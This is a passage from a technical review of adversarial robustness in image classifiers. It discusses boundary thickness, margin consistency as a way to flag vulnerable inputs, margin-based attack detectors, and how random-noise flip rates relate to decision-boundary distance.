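A few training images can change the distance to the decision boundary in one part of the input space and leave most of the rest largely unaffected. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 of the CIFAR-10 training images with adversarially perturbed versions and continued training. For those 100 images, the distance to the boundary in the direction of the original perturbation increased greatly. It changed much less for 1,000 images that they had left unaltered, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

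DeepFool often overestimates distances, so the exact figures are uncertain. The large differences in distance between frequencies, and their reversal when the data changed, are harder to attribute to this error.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) report in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* that neither the minimum nor the average distance to the decision boundary could distinguish networks with different levels of robustness, so they propose a measure called boundary thickness.

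To calculate boundary thickness, researchers draw a straight line from a training image to an adversarial example made from it. Along the line, they track the network's probability for the original class minus its probability for the adversarial class. Thickness is the length of the stretch where this difference lies between two chosen values, usually 0 and 0.75, averaged over many images. If the values are 0 and 1 and the line ends at the nearest boundary point instead of an adversarial example, the length of the stretch is the distance from the image to the boundary.

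Boundary thickness was tested on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by changing one setting at a time: the learning rate, two kinds of weight penalty, the stopping point, or a method that masks part of each image. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller robust generalisation gap (robust accuracy on training images minus that on test images). The average distance to the boundary did not show this pattern, and the minimum distance was almost zero for every network.

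However, any difference in robust accuracy shows up in the exact distances. If two networks differ in robust accuracy at perturbation size 8/255, they have different shares of test images that are correctly classified and lie beyond that l-infinity distance from the boundary. The same holds for training images, so the distances in both sets together determine the generalisation gap. The objection therefore applies only to particular summaries and estimates of distance. Two networks can have the same average distance but different lower tails, as the earlier examples show. Yang and colleagues also estimated each distance along the direction of an attack, which gives only an upper bound on the true distance.

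Thickness, on the other hand, can change when robustness does not. In a two-class linear classifier, a line that crosses the whole band between 0 and 0.75 gives a thickness of

ln 7 / ‖w‖₂ ≈ 1.95 / ‖w‖₂

The earlier classifier with w = (3, 4) has a thickness of 0.39. Multiplying its weights and constant by ten reduces the thickness to 0.039 without moving the boundary. Thickness therefore partly measures how confident the network is, which may explain why it was a useful indicator among networks trained in similar ways.

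A thicker boundary did not prevent adversarial examples in networks trained without adversarial training. Yang and colleagues found that mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, gave thicker boundaries than ordinary training and better accuracy on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions. But under a 20-step attack of size 8/255, a mixup-trained network classified only 2.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

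## Can the output margin identify vulnerable inputs?

The counterexamples to the 2017 argument show that output margins can rank images in the wrong order of distance, but not how often this happens in trained networks. Ngnawé and colleagues measured how often it happens in 32 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They wanted a practical way to identify vulnerable images in deployment, where attacking every image takes too long but the network already computes the logit margin with each prediction.

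### Margin consistency

A network is margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one closer to the decision boundary has the smaller logit margin. The logit margin is the difference between the predicted class's logit and the next-highest logit.

An image is vulnerable at perturbation size ε if its boundary distance is at most ε, and robust otherwise. Margin consistency is necessary for a detector to separate vulnerable from robust images with a single margin threshold at every ε. The proof for a finite set of images has two parts.

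- Suppose that the network is margin-consistent, and let λ be the largest margin among the images that are vulnerable at ε. Every robust image is further from the boundary than all of these, so its margin is larger than λ. The threshold λ therefore separates the two groups.
- Suppose instead that image A is nearer the boundary than image B, but A's margin is at least as large. Choose ε between their distances, so that A is vulnerable and B is robust. Any threshold high enough to flag A also flags B, so no threshold works at this ε.

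The published definition also requires images equally far from the decision boundary to have equal margins. A threshold can work without this condition, because images at the same distance are vulnerable at the same perturbation sizes. The published proof that a working threshold implies margin consistency doesn't cover ties in distance, but they hardly matter in practice.

### Three measures of agreement

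No real network is perfectly margin-consistent, so the researchers used the Kendall rank correlation to measure how closely the two rankings agree. Across every pair of images, it is the share that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A correlation of 0.75 means that the rankings agree on 87.5% of pairs.

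The other two measures apply to a fixed perturbation size. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen robust one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The false positive rate at 95% detection is the share of robust images flagged when the threshold is just high enough to flag 95% of the vulnerable ones.

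A detector can do well at one perturbation size even if its ranking is imperfect. For example, four images at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 might have margins of 2, 1, 5 and 4. The two rankings agree on four of the six pairs, so the Kendall correlation is only 0.33. At ε = 0.5, however, both vulnerable images have smaller margins than both robust ones, so the AUROC is 1.

### Results for adversarially trained networks

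Most of the networks came from RobustBench, and the researchers trained a few more themselves. The boundary distances are the FAB estimates described earlier. These estimates matched AutoAttack's robust accuracy even more closely on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, with an average difference of 0.48 percentage points on CIFAR-100. The researchers also tested networks trained against l2 perturbations, and ImageNet networks on a smaller number of images.

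| Networks | Perturbation size | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of the 19 for CIFAR-10 | 8/255, l-infinity | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
| The other two for CIFAR-10 | 8/255, l-infinity | 0.28 and 0.43 | 0.67 and 0.83 | 83% and 83% |
| 13 for CIFAR-100 | 8/255, l-infinity | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
| 10 for CIFAR-10 | 0.5, l2 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 6% to 22% |
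| 5 for ImageNet | 4/255, l-infinity | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 25% to 36% |

For most of these networks, a small margin is a good sign that an image is vulnerable, but not a reliable one. Suppose 500 of 1,000 images are vulnerable and the false positive rate is 20%. A threshold that flags 475 of the vulnerable images would miss 25 and wrongly flag 100 robust ones. That might be accurate enough for choosing which images to attack or verify more thoroughly, but not for guaranteeing that a particular image is safe.

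More robust networks were not more margin-consistent. One CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 67.7% had a correlation of 0.73, and another with a robust accuracy of 36.9% had 0.75. The threshold has to be set separately for each network because scores have no common unit. At the same perturbation size of 8/255, the margin below which 95% of vulnerable images fell ranged from 1.2 to 11.0 across the CIFAR-10 networks.

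Setting the threshold takes relatively few attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked a random sample of images and chose the margin threshold that best reproduced the sample's robust accuracy. They then estimated robust accuracy on the full test set as the share of images that were correctly classified with a margin above the threshold. With 300 attacked images, the estimate was off by less than two percentage points on average for most networks, but it was inaccurate for the two networks with low correlations.

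Margins can also show which classes are more vulnerable. In a strongly margin-consistent network, the classes whose images lay closer to the decision boundary also had smaller margins, and the correlation between distance and margin stayed high within each class. That correlation varied so much across classes in a weakly consistent network that comparing their margins would be misleading.

Some apparent disagreements between the rankings may come from errors in the attack-based distances. Carlini and colleagues found that these errors vary from image to image. The AutoAttack comparison covers only the number of images within 8/255, not the order of images on either side of that threshold.

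### The two exceptions

The two networks with low correlations, from *MMA Training* and *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, were both trained with methods that directly increase boundary distances. (One table credits the first network to a different research group, but the text and a second table credit it to *MMA Training*.) The second network is among the more robust in the comparison, with a robust accuracy of 63.9%, yet its margins poorly predict which of its images are robust.

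Two networks are weak evidence that the training objective is the cause. A network trained with the MMA method against l2 perturbations had an AUROC of 0.96 and a correlation of 0.66, which was the lowest of the ten l2 networks but not unusual.

Uneven spacing of the final layer's weight vectors doesn't explain the exceptions either. Replacing the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary in the last hidden layer, which allows for uneven spacing, raised the two correlations only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45. The correlations for most of the other networks also changed little. So the linear boundaries in feature space are in the wrong place to give the distances in pixel space, however the logit margins are scaled.

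The features still contain much of the missing information. For each of the two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network, with five layers of 512 neurons, to predict an image's boundary distance from its features. They used 5,000 training images, holding back 1,000 of them for validation. They call the prediction a learned pseudo-margin.

| Network | Score | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection |
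|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MMA Training* | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| *MMA Training* | Learned pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics* | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics* | Learned pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The improvement is large, but the pseudo-margin still does worse than the plain logit margin of most other networks. It also requires attacking thousands of images first, and errors in those attacks carry over to it.

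### Why the rankings might agree

Ngnawé and colleagues hypothesized that the layers before the last one scale distances by a constant factor. To test this, they measured the distance in the last hidden layer between each image and the nearest adversarial example that FAB had found. This feature distance correlated with both the boundary distance in pixel space and the logit margin.

Both correlations fit the hypothesis, but the argument for it assumes that the network maps the nearest boundary point in pixel space to the nearest boundary point in feature space. A network can produce only some of the points in its feature space, so the nearest boundary point there may not correspond to any picture.

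The main theorem of *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) relates the radius within which a label is safe to the output margin divided by a local Lipschitz constant, a ratio like the one in the first-order estimate. Using this ratio to correct the ranking requires estimating the constant for each image, whereas the margin alone needs no extra computation.

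Very long training could destroy the agreement. If training continues well after a network has fitted all its training images, the features of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, which is called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, every image of a class would have the same features and the same margin, whatever its distance from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues note that the collapse is never quite complete in practice, and suggest that the remaining differences between features reflect each image's distance. They did not measure how margin consistency changes during training.

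### Networks without adversarial training

Bartlett and colleagues made their 2017 argument about an ordinarily trained AlexNet, but all the networks in this comparison had adversarial training of some kind. Ngnawé and colleagues left out ordinary networks because an adversary can change nearly every label they predict at the usual perturbation sizes. Without robust images to compare with the vulnerable ones, the AUROC is undefined.

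The ranking would still be meaningful at smaller perturbation sizes, where only some images are vulnerable. Cubuk and colleagues found a strong correlation on MNIST between leads and the perturbation size an attack needed, which is indirect evidence that the ranking holds. A comparable test on CIFAR-10, with distances measured by a strong attack and a rank correlation over the whole test set, would address the 2017 argument much more directly.

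Margins are useful in ordinary networks too when the changes to the input are not adversarial. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes to images: a two-degree rotation, slight increases in brightness and contrast, weak noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Images with larger logit margins kept their labels under more of these changes, with a Spearman rank correlation between 0.40 and 0.68 across their combinations of network and dataset.

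Kalita and Singh also used the margin to derive a guarantee. A change can flip an image's label only if the margin is at most √2 times the l2 distance that the scores move. To set a threshold, they applied the six changes to each of 1,000 unlabelled images and recorded √2 times the largest distance that each image's scores moved. With a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these 1,000 values. For a new image from the same source, there is at most a 5% probability that its margin exceeds the threshold and one of the six changes still flips its label.

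The bound held in all 84 runs at every tolerance tested, and checking a new image takes only one pass through the network. But the bound covers only the six changes used to set the threshold and images from the same source. An adversary can choose a different change that moves the scores much further.

In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure something that sounds like margin consistency but is much easier to achieve. They trained networks to identify five growth patterns of lung cancer from 143 microscope slides. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 on training data and 0.64 on validation data as evidence that their method is robust.

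These correlations are between the logit margin and the distance to the decision boundary in feature space. If the weight vectors in the final layer were equally spaced, the correlation would be exactly 1 in any network, robust or not. The study reports no boundary distances in pixel space, so it adds no evidence about whether small margins identify slides that the network would misclassify after a small change to their pixels.

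### Do adversarial examples have small margins?

Finding unaltered images that an adversary could exploit is a different task from recognising images that an adversary has already altered. The adversarial examples that Ngnawé and colleagues used to measure distances had very small logit margins. For a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, 99% of them had a margin below 0.06, while the threshold for flagging vulnerable images was 11.04, so the same threshold would have flagged nearly all of them.

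However, FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label, so its adversarial examples lie just across the boundary, where the two highest scores are almost equal. A real adversary has no reason to stop there. If the boundary is 2/255 away and changes of up to 8/255 are allowed, the adversary can use the remaining 6/255 to increase the wrong class's lead. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work.

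Kalita and Singh's results show that flagging low-confidence predictions can be worse than guessing at detecting attacks. They attacked 14 ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of projected gradient descent, which keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped. With perturbations of only 2/255 in l-infinity norm, they used the probability of the predicted class to distinguish attacked images from unaltered ones, expecting it to be higher for unaltered images. The AUROC was 0.37, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the predicted class usually had a higher probability on the attacked image. High confidence implies a large logit margin. For example, a probability of 99% requires a margin of at least ln 99, or about 4.6.

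A score based on whether the prediction stayed the same under the six mild changes did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83. An adversary who knew about this score could evade it by also making the wrong label stable under those changes, but these attacks fooled the network much less often.

A Lipschitz constant does limit how large an adversarial example's margin can be. Zhang and colleagues use this limit in the detector described earlier. Let x be the original image with predicted class i, and x′ the adversarial example with predicted class k. Write q for the logit margin. Because q is the lead over the closest rival, it is no larger than the lead over any particular rival:

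q(x) ≤ f_i(x) − f_k(x) and q(x′) ≤ f_k(x′) − f_i(x′)

Adding these and rearranging the scores gives

q(x) + q(x′) ≤ ( f_i(x) − f_i(x′) ) + ( f_k(x′) − f_k(x) ) ≤ √2 · L · ‖x′ − x‖₂

where L is the network's Lipschitz constant in l2. With L = 1 and a change of length 0.5, the two margins add up to at most 0.71. If the original image had a margin of 0.6, the adversarial example's margin can't exceed 0.11. The more clearly the network classified the original, the closer to the boundary the altered image must stay.

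The defender sees only one image and doesn't know the original's margin, so it is safest to assume that margin was zero. The detector then rejects every input with a margin below √2 · L · r, where r is the largest l2 change the defender must guard against. This catches every successful attack within r, whatever method the adversary used, provided L is a valid bound.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on SortNet, a network whose design guarantees L = 1. The rule caught all the adversarial examples, as it must, but also refused 10.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images at r = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. The researchers report that it did much better than a rule that refuses every image whose certified radius is below r, which refused 59.0% at r = 0.3. But the two rules are algebraically identical when they use the same constants, so the difference must come from how the researchers calculated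 the radii or ran the comparison.

For ordinary networks, a valid L is far too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each input. Their simpler detector runs its own ten-step attack on the input z, staying within distance r, and ends at a point z′. With q now measuring the lead of the class predicted at z, so that it can become negative at z′, the estimate is

L′ = ( q(z) − q(z′) ) / ( √2 · r )

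The detector refuses the input if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · r. But substituting the estimate turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′), and the condition reduces to

q(z′) ≤ 0

The detector thus rejects an input exactly when its own attack removes the predicted class's lead. The original margin cancels out, so the detector tests whether the decision boundary lies within r of the input. This works on adversarial examples because the original image, which has a different label, is within r of the adversarial one.

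Unaltered images near the boundary also fail the test, which causes false alarms. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, this detector caught every adversarial example but rejected 15.3% of unaltered images at r = 0.05 and 29.5% at r = 0.1. Adversarial training moves more images away from the boundary, so it reduces false alarms, as it did for the version of the detector described earlier.

With an estimated constant, the guarantee covers an attack only if L′ is at least as large as a value that depends on the original image. Between 63% and 83% of the adversarial examples in the main CIFAR-10 tests met this condition. Checking it requires the original image, so a defender who sees only the altered image can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

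Zhang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that searched for the misclassified image with the largest margin. None of these images got past the detector on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% of attempts succeeded on ImageNet. But the guarantee covered only 9.0% of the caught examples on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.1, down from 76.4%, although a larger estimate of L raised this to 98.0%. Because the detector's decision depends on whether its own ten-step attack succeeds, a more direct test would search for misclassified images on which that attack fails.

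## How random noise flips labels, and the 2017 CIFAR-10 measurement

Bartlett and colleagues supported their argument by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images and counting how often the predicted label changed. The flip rate is the share of random perturbations from a stated distribution that change the label. A higher flip rate suggests a closer decision boundary, but converting the rate into a distance requires an assumption about the boundary's shape. The half-space model makes the simplest assumption, that the boundary is flat near the image.

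### Flip rates for a flat boundary

Suppose that an image lies at l2 distance r from a flat boundary, and let n be the direction, of length 1, that points from the image straight at it. Any noise vector δ is the sum of a part along n, of size n · δ, and a part that runs parallel to the boundary. The parallel part moves the image sideways without bringing it any closer, so the label flips exactly when

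n · δ > r

Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the component n · δ is a weighted sum of independent bell-curve changes. Because the squares of the weights add up to 1, this sum also follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, whichever way n points and however many pixels there are. This gives

flip rate = Φ( −r / s )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. The label of an image on the boundary flips half the time. At a distance of one standard deviation it flips 16% of the time, at two 2.3% and at three 0.13%.

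The same formula converts a measured flip rate into the distance to the boundary, r = −s · Φ⁻¹(flip rate). *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which noise with s = 0.1 flips a linear classifier's label 1% of the time. The boundary is then 0.23 away, in any number of dimensions. The typical length of the noise, s√d, does grow with the number of input values d. It is about 0.17 in three dimensions and about 5.5 for CIFAR-10 images. In this example, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is more than 20 times as long as the shortest change that flips the label, yet it flips the label only 1% of the time.

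Ford and colleagues explain this using the geometry of spheres. In high dimensions, nearly all noise vectors have almost the same length, so the noisy copies lie close to the surface of a sphere around the image. The boundary cuts a cap off this sphere, and the flip rate is the cap's share of the surface. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% must pass very near the centre.

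### How far a random direction has to go

A random direction of length 1 has d components whose squares add up to 1, so its component along n is typically about 1/√d. Moving a distance t in that direction brings the image only about t/√d closer to the boundary. Reaching the boundary takes about √d times the boundary distance r, or 55r for CIFAR-10.

The distance to the boundary varies widely around this figure, depending on the direction. If the image can move either forwards or backwards along a random line, the median distance to a flat boundary is about 1.5 √d · r, and for 90% of lines the distance is between 0.5 and 16 times √d · r. Gaussian noise of typical length √d · r flips the label 16% of the time, and noise half as long flips it 2.3% of the time. Noise of typical length 0.1 √d · r practically never flips it, although this noise is still more than five times as long as the change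 an adversary needs.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general version that covers mixtures of random and chosen noise. They pick a random subspace with m dimensions and let an adversary choose the shortest perturbation within it that changes the label. For a linear classifier, its length is approximately

√(d/m) · r

With m = 1 this is the random-direction case, and with m = d the adversary is unrestricted. If m is 1% of d, the adversary needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the boundary distance. A network that is very vulnerable to chosen perturbations is therefore also vulnerable to perturbations that are mostly random.

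### The curvature condition

The extension to curved boundaries needs a measure of how strongly a boundary bends. At each boundary point, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side of it, and they do the same on the other side. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius they find anywhere on the boundary. It is zero for a plane and 1/R for a sphere of radius R. The √(d/m) rule still holds, up to constant factors and with high probability, if

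κ · r ≤ 0.2 · m / (ζ · d)

Here ζ depends on m and the required probability. It is close to 1 when the subspace has several hundred dimensions and much larger when the subspace has only a few.

The condition is demanding because an image has to move far in a random direction to reach the boundary. It moves sideways by about √d · r. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent plane by about d · r²/(2R). Keeping this departure below a tenth of r requires a radius of at least 5d · r, or about 15,000 times the boundary distance for CIFAR-10. This matches the condition for m = 1 and ζ = 1. The factor ζ allows for random directions that run almost parallel to the boundary, along which the image must move much further. In the two-class theorem at 80% probability, ζ is about 1,087 for a single direction, so the radius must be almost 17 million times the boundary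 distance. For a random subspace of 31 dimensions, about 1% of CIFAR-10's, a radius of 1,200 times the boundary distance is enough.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the rule may also hold for boundaries that don't meet them. With more than two classes, the condition applies separately to the boundary between the predicted class and each other nearby class, so it can hold even where two of these boundaries meet at a sharp corner. The proof also requires each boundary to be smooth, but a ReLU network's boundary has creases.

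To test the rule, Fawzi and colleagues compared the shortest perturbation they could find in a random subspace with the shortest one in the whole image space. They used 1,000 images for each of three networks: LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19. For each image, they took the ratio of the two lengths and divided it by √(d/m). The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the results, and every mean would be 1 if the rule were exact.

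| Network and dataset | Subspace with 1/4 of the dimensions | 1/36 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The agreement is close. For CIFAR-10, a flat boundary would give a mean of about 1.02 in the smallest subspaces, and the measured mean was 1.10. The difference might mean that the boundary bends slightly away from the images, or that the search overestimated distances more within subspaces.

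However, the table does not test single random directions, for which the curvature condition is strictest. Even in the smallest CIFAR-10 subspace, the adversary could choose any direction within about 31 dimensions. The evidence for single directions comes mainly from two-dimensional slices through the boundary, each containing a random direction and the shortest perturbation. The boundary looked nearly flat in these slices except where two classes' boundaries met. Fawzi and colleagues did not calculate κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

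### Uniform noise

Bartlett and colleagues used uniform noise, which changes each colour value by an amount drawn evenly from the interval between −a and a. These changes have a standard deviation of a/√3. If the direction n spreads its weight over many pixels, the central limit theorem makes n · δ nearly Gaussian, so the half-space formula applies with s = a/√3. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, state the general condition, which covers any noise that is independent across pixels, provided no single term dominates the weighted sum.

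The approximation fails if n depends on a single pixel. For example, if the boundary is 0.2 away and each value changes by at most 0.15, the label never flips, but the formula gives a flip rate of about 1%.

In the formula r is still an l2 distance, although uniform noise limits the change to each pixel separately. Uniform noise therefore ranks images by l2 distance when the half-space model holds, and this can differ from their order in l-infinity. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, work out how the two kinds of distance are related. They ask how large a must be for uniform noise to flip a fixed small share of labels, and compare this with the l-infinity boundary distance. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the ratio is proportional to

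‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

This is also the image's l2 distance divided by its l-infinity distance, so it lies between 1 and √d. For a random w in many dimensions, it is about 0.8 √d, or 44 for CIFAR-10.

Their result for deep networks requires only that, within a certain distance of the image, the boundary stays between two parallel planes on either side of its nearest point, so the boundary need not be smooth. If the planes lie at 0.9 r and 1.1 r, the bounds for a flat boundary change by at most 10%. Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant on a linear classifier for handwritten digits and used it to predict the noise level that flips 1.5% of labels for VGG-19. Their predictions for 200 ImageNet images were accurate on average for uniform noise in several norms. They also treated rounding of brightness values as uniform noise and correctly predicted that most images keep their label when stored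 with only three bits.

The effect of noise was less predictable when only certain pixels were affected. Images with large white areas often withstood more Gaussian noise than the theory allowed when it was added only to nearly white pixels. White pixels are often background, so the network's decision boundary probably depends on them less than the theory assumes.

### More than one rival class

An image classifier with ten classes has up to nine boundaries between the predicted class and the others, and noise may carry the image across several of them at once. Adding up the flip rates for each boundary would count such cases more than once. For two flat boundaries with flip rates of 1% each, the combined rate is 1.99% if they are perpendicular and 1% if they coincide.

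Han and colleagues derive the exact flip rate for linear classifiers from a normal distribution with one dimension per rival class and correlations set by the angles between the boundaries. For a deep network, they replace each boundary distance with its first-order estimate, so the estimated flip rate depends on local sensitivity as well as the output margin. They show that the softmax probability, which uses only the leads, can match the flip rate for a linear classifier if the gradients of the leads are perpendicular and equally long. It was a poor estimate in their experiments on trained networks.

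Their estimates were most accurate for weak noise and for networks trained with a penalty on the gradient, as expected if these networks are closer to linear. Averaging the leads and gradients over several noisy copies of an image worked slightly better than using the unaltered image alone. For 50 images and a ResNet-18, the averaging method took 6 seconds on a graphics processor. Counting flips directly took almost 20 minutes, because the counts stabilized only after about 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

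### Equal distances with different flip rates

A curved boundary breaks the link between flip rate and distance. Let κ₁, κ₂ and so on be the boundary's curvatures in the d − 1 perpendicular directions along its surface, measured at its nearest point to the image. As before, a curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the image and negative where it bends away. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the sideways components of the noise, the label flips when

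n · δ > r − ½ ( κ₁t₁² + κ₂t₂² + … )

to a first approximation. Each t² averages s², so the bracket averages s²K, where K is the sum of all the curvatures. If many directions contribute to K, the bracket varies little from one noise vector to the next, and

flip rate ≈ Φ( −( r − ½ s²K ) / s )

Noise thus acts as if the boundary were closer when K is positive and further away when K is negative. The three images here are all 0.2 from the boundary, with s = 0.0866 and 3,072 input values. The curved boundaries are parts of spheres with a radius of 200.

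| Shape of the boundary | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Bends towards the image | 5.0% |
| Flat | 1.05% |
| Bends away from the image | 0.15% |

The top and bottom rates differ by a factor of 34, although an adversary needs a change of exactly the same length in both cases. The bending is very slight, since the radius of 200 is more than three times the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one, the two images farthest apart in the space. This slight bending has such a large effect because it adds up over 3,071 sideways directions.

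*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that, near natural images, the decision boundaries of real networks are nearly flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. Those few directions may therefore contribute most of K. Many of them are the same for different images.

In the ordinarily trained networks that Paiton and colleagues measured, the boundary bent away from the image on average, so the formula for a flat boundary would tend to overestimate the distance between them. They also note that a boundary can bend only so sharply towards an image. At the boundary point nearest the image, the radius of the bend must exceed the distance to the image, since otherwise another point on the boundary would be nearer.

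Their search in perpendicular directions is further evidence against a simple flat boundary. In a linear classifier with ten classes, an image has at most nine flat boundaries around it. If each new search direction is at right angles to all earlier ones, an exact search cannot reach the same boundary twice, so it finds at most nine. Yet in an ordinarily trained network, the tenth direction still reached a nearby boundary for most images. Either the boundary curves towards the images in some directions, or the search did not find the exact nearest points. A boundary can curve this way in a few dozen directions and still look flat in most random slices.

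### The 2017 measurement

Bartlett and colleagues added uniform noise "at scale 0.15" to the 100 CIFAR-10 inputs with the lowest margins. The noise flipped the label in 5.86% of cases, compared with 0.04% for high-margin inputs. They did not test adversarial examples.

The paper does not give several details that are needed to interpret these rates:

- The noise interval. A scale of 0.15 could mean changes between −0.15 and 0.15, an interval with a total width of 0.15, or a standard deviation of 0.15.
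- The pixel scaling. Pixel values might have run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, or the researchers might have standardised them. On the 0-to-255 scale, the noise would be a small fraction of one brightness step.
- The number of draws. Since 5.86% of 100 images is not a whole number, they must have drawn noise more than once per image. If every image had the same number of draws, there were at least seven.
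- The high-margin group. They give neither its size nor its range of margins. A rate that rounds to 0.04% requires at least 2,223 noisy images, unless no two decimals of it are reliable.
- The source of the images, which could be the training set or the test set.

The last detail determines what kind of images were in the low-margin group. If the network misclassified more than 100 of the 10,000 test images, the 100 lowest test margins all belonged to confident mistakes. Noise might rarely flip these labels, and a flip could even correct one. The AlexNet eventually classified every training image correctly, so its lowest training margins belonged to images it got right only narrowly. The relatively high flip rate fits training images better, but it does not prove that they were used.

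### From flip rates to distances

The half-space formula can still give a rough interpretation of the two rates if we assume that the noise is uniform between −0.15 and 0.15, pixel values run from 0 to 1, the boundary is flat, and all images within a group are equally far from it. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.15/√3, or 0.0866.

| | 100 lowest-margin inputs | High-margin inputs |
|---|---|---|
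| Flip rate | 5.86% | 0.04% |
| Distance in standard deviations | 1.57 | 3.35 |
| Implied l2 distance | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The flip rates differ by a factor of about 147, though the distances differ only by a factor of about two. The normal distribution's tail falls off so steeply that a small increase in distance makes flips far rarer. With this noise, the flip rate is 12% at a distance of 0.1, 1% at 0.2, 0.03% at 0.3, two in a million at 0.4 and four in a billion at 0.5.

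Both implied distances are well below 0.5, the usual l2 size for attacks on CIFAR-10. If the assumptions hold, an adversary allowed changes of that size could flip every label in both groups. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.29 moves each colour value by only 1.3 brightness steps out of 255. The random noise moves values by up to 38 steps. Its typical length is 4.8, about 17 times the implied distance for the high-margin group and 35 times that for the low-margin group.

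Sampling error affects the ratio of the flip rates much more than the distances. If the high-margin rate came from 10,000 noisy images, it represents four flips, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.01% to 0.10%. The two groups' flip rates could then differ by a factor of about 60 to 500, but the high-margin distance would still be between 0.27 and 0.32.

The unknown noise scale matters more. The table shows the implied distances for other readings of "scale 0.15", all converted to a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

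| Noise | Standard deviation | Low-margin distance | High-margin distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −0.15 to 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Uniform from −0.075 to 0.075 | 0.043 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Standard deviation of 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Uniform from −0.15 to 0.15, with pixel values first divided by 0.25 | 0.022 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The high-margin distance is between 0.07 and 0.50, but it is always 2.1 times the low-margin distance, because changing the noise scale multiplies both by the same number. The roughly twofold difference between the groups therefore doesn't depend on the noise scale, though it does depend on the assumption that the boundary is flat. If every image in both groups were 0.21 from the boundary, gentle curvature with a radius of about 150 could produce both flip rates, provided the boundary bent towards the low-margin images and away from the high-margin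 ones. Nobody has shown that curvature varies with margin in this way, but the measurement can't exclude it.

### Fragile inputs within a group

The assumption of equal distances within each group is the least realistic. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that the distance to the boundary can vary greatly between images in one dataset. An average flip rate can't show this variation, because a few images close to the boundary can account for nearly all the flips.

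Here are two possible sets of distances for each group, assuming the high-margin group also has 100 images. The boundary is flat and the noise is uniform between −0.15 and 0.15.

| Group | Boundary distances | Average flip rate | Labels an adversary can flip at l2 size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low margin | All 100 images at 0.14 | 5.9% | 100 |
| Low margin | 12 images at 0.0026, 88 at 1.0 | 5.9% | 12 |
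| High margin | All 100 images at 0.29 | 0.04% | 100 |
| High margin | 1 image at 0.15, 99 at 1.0 | 0.04% | 1 |

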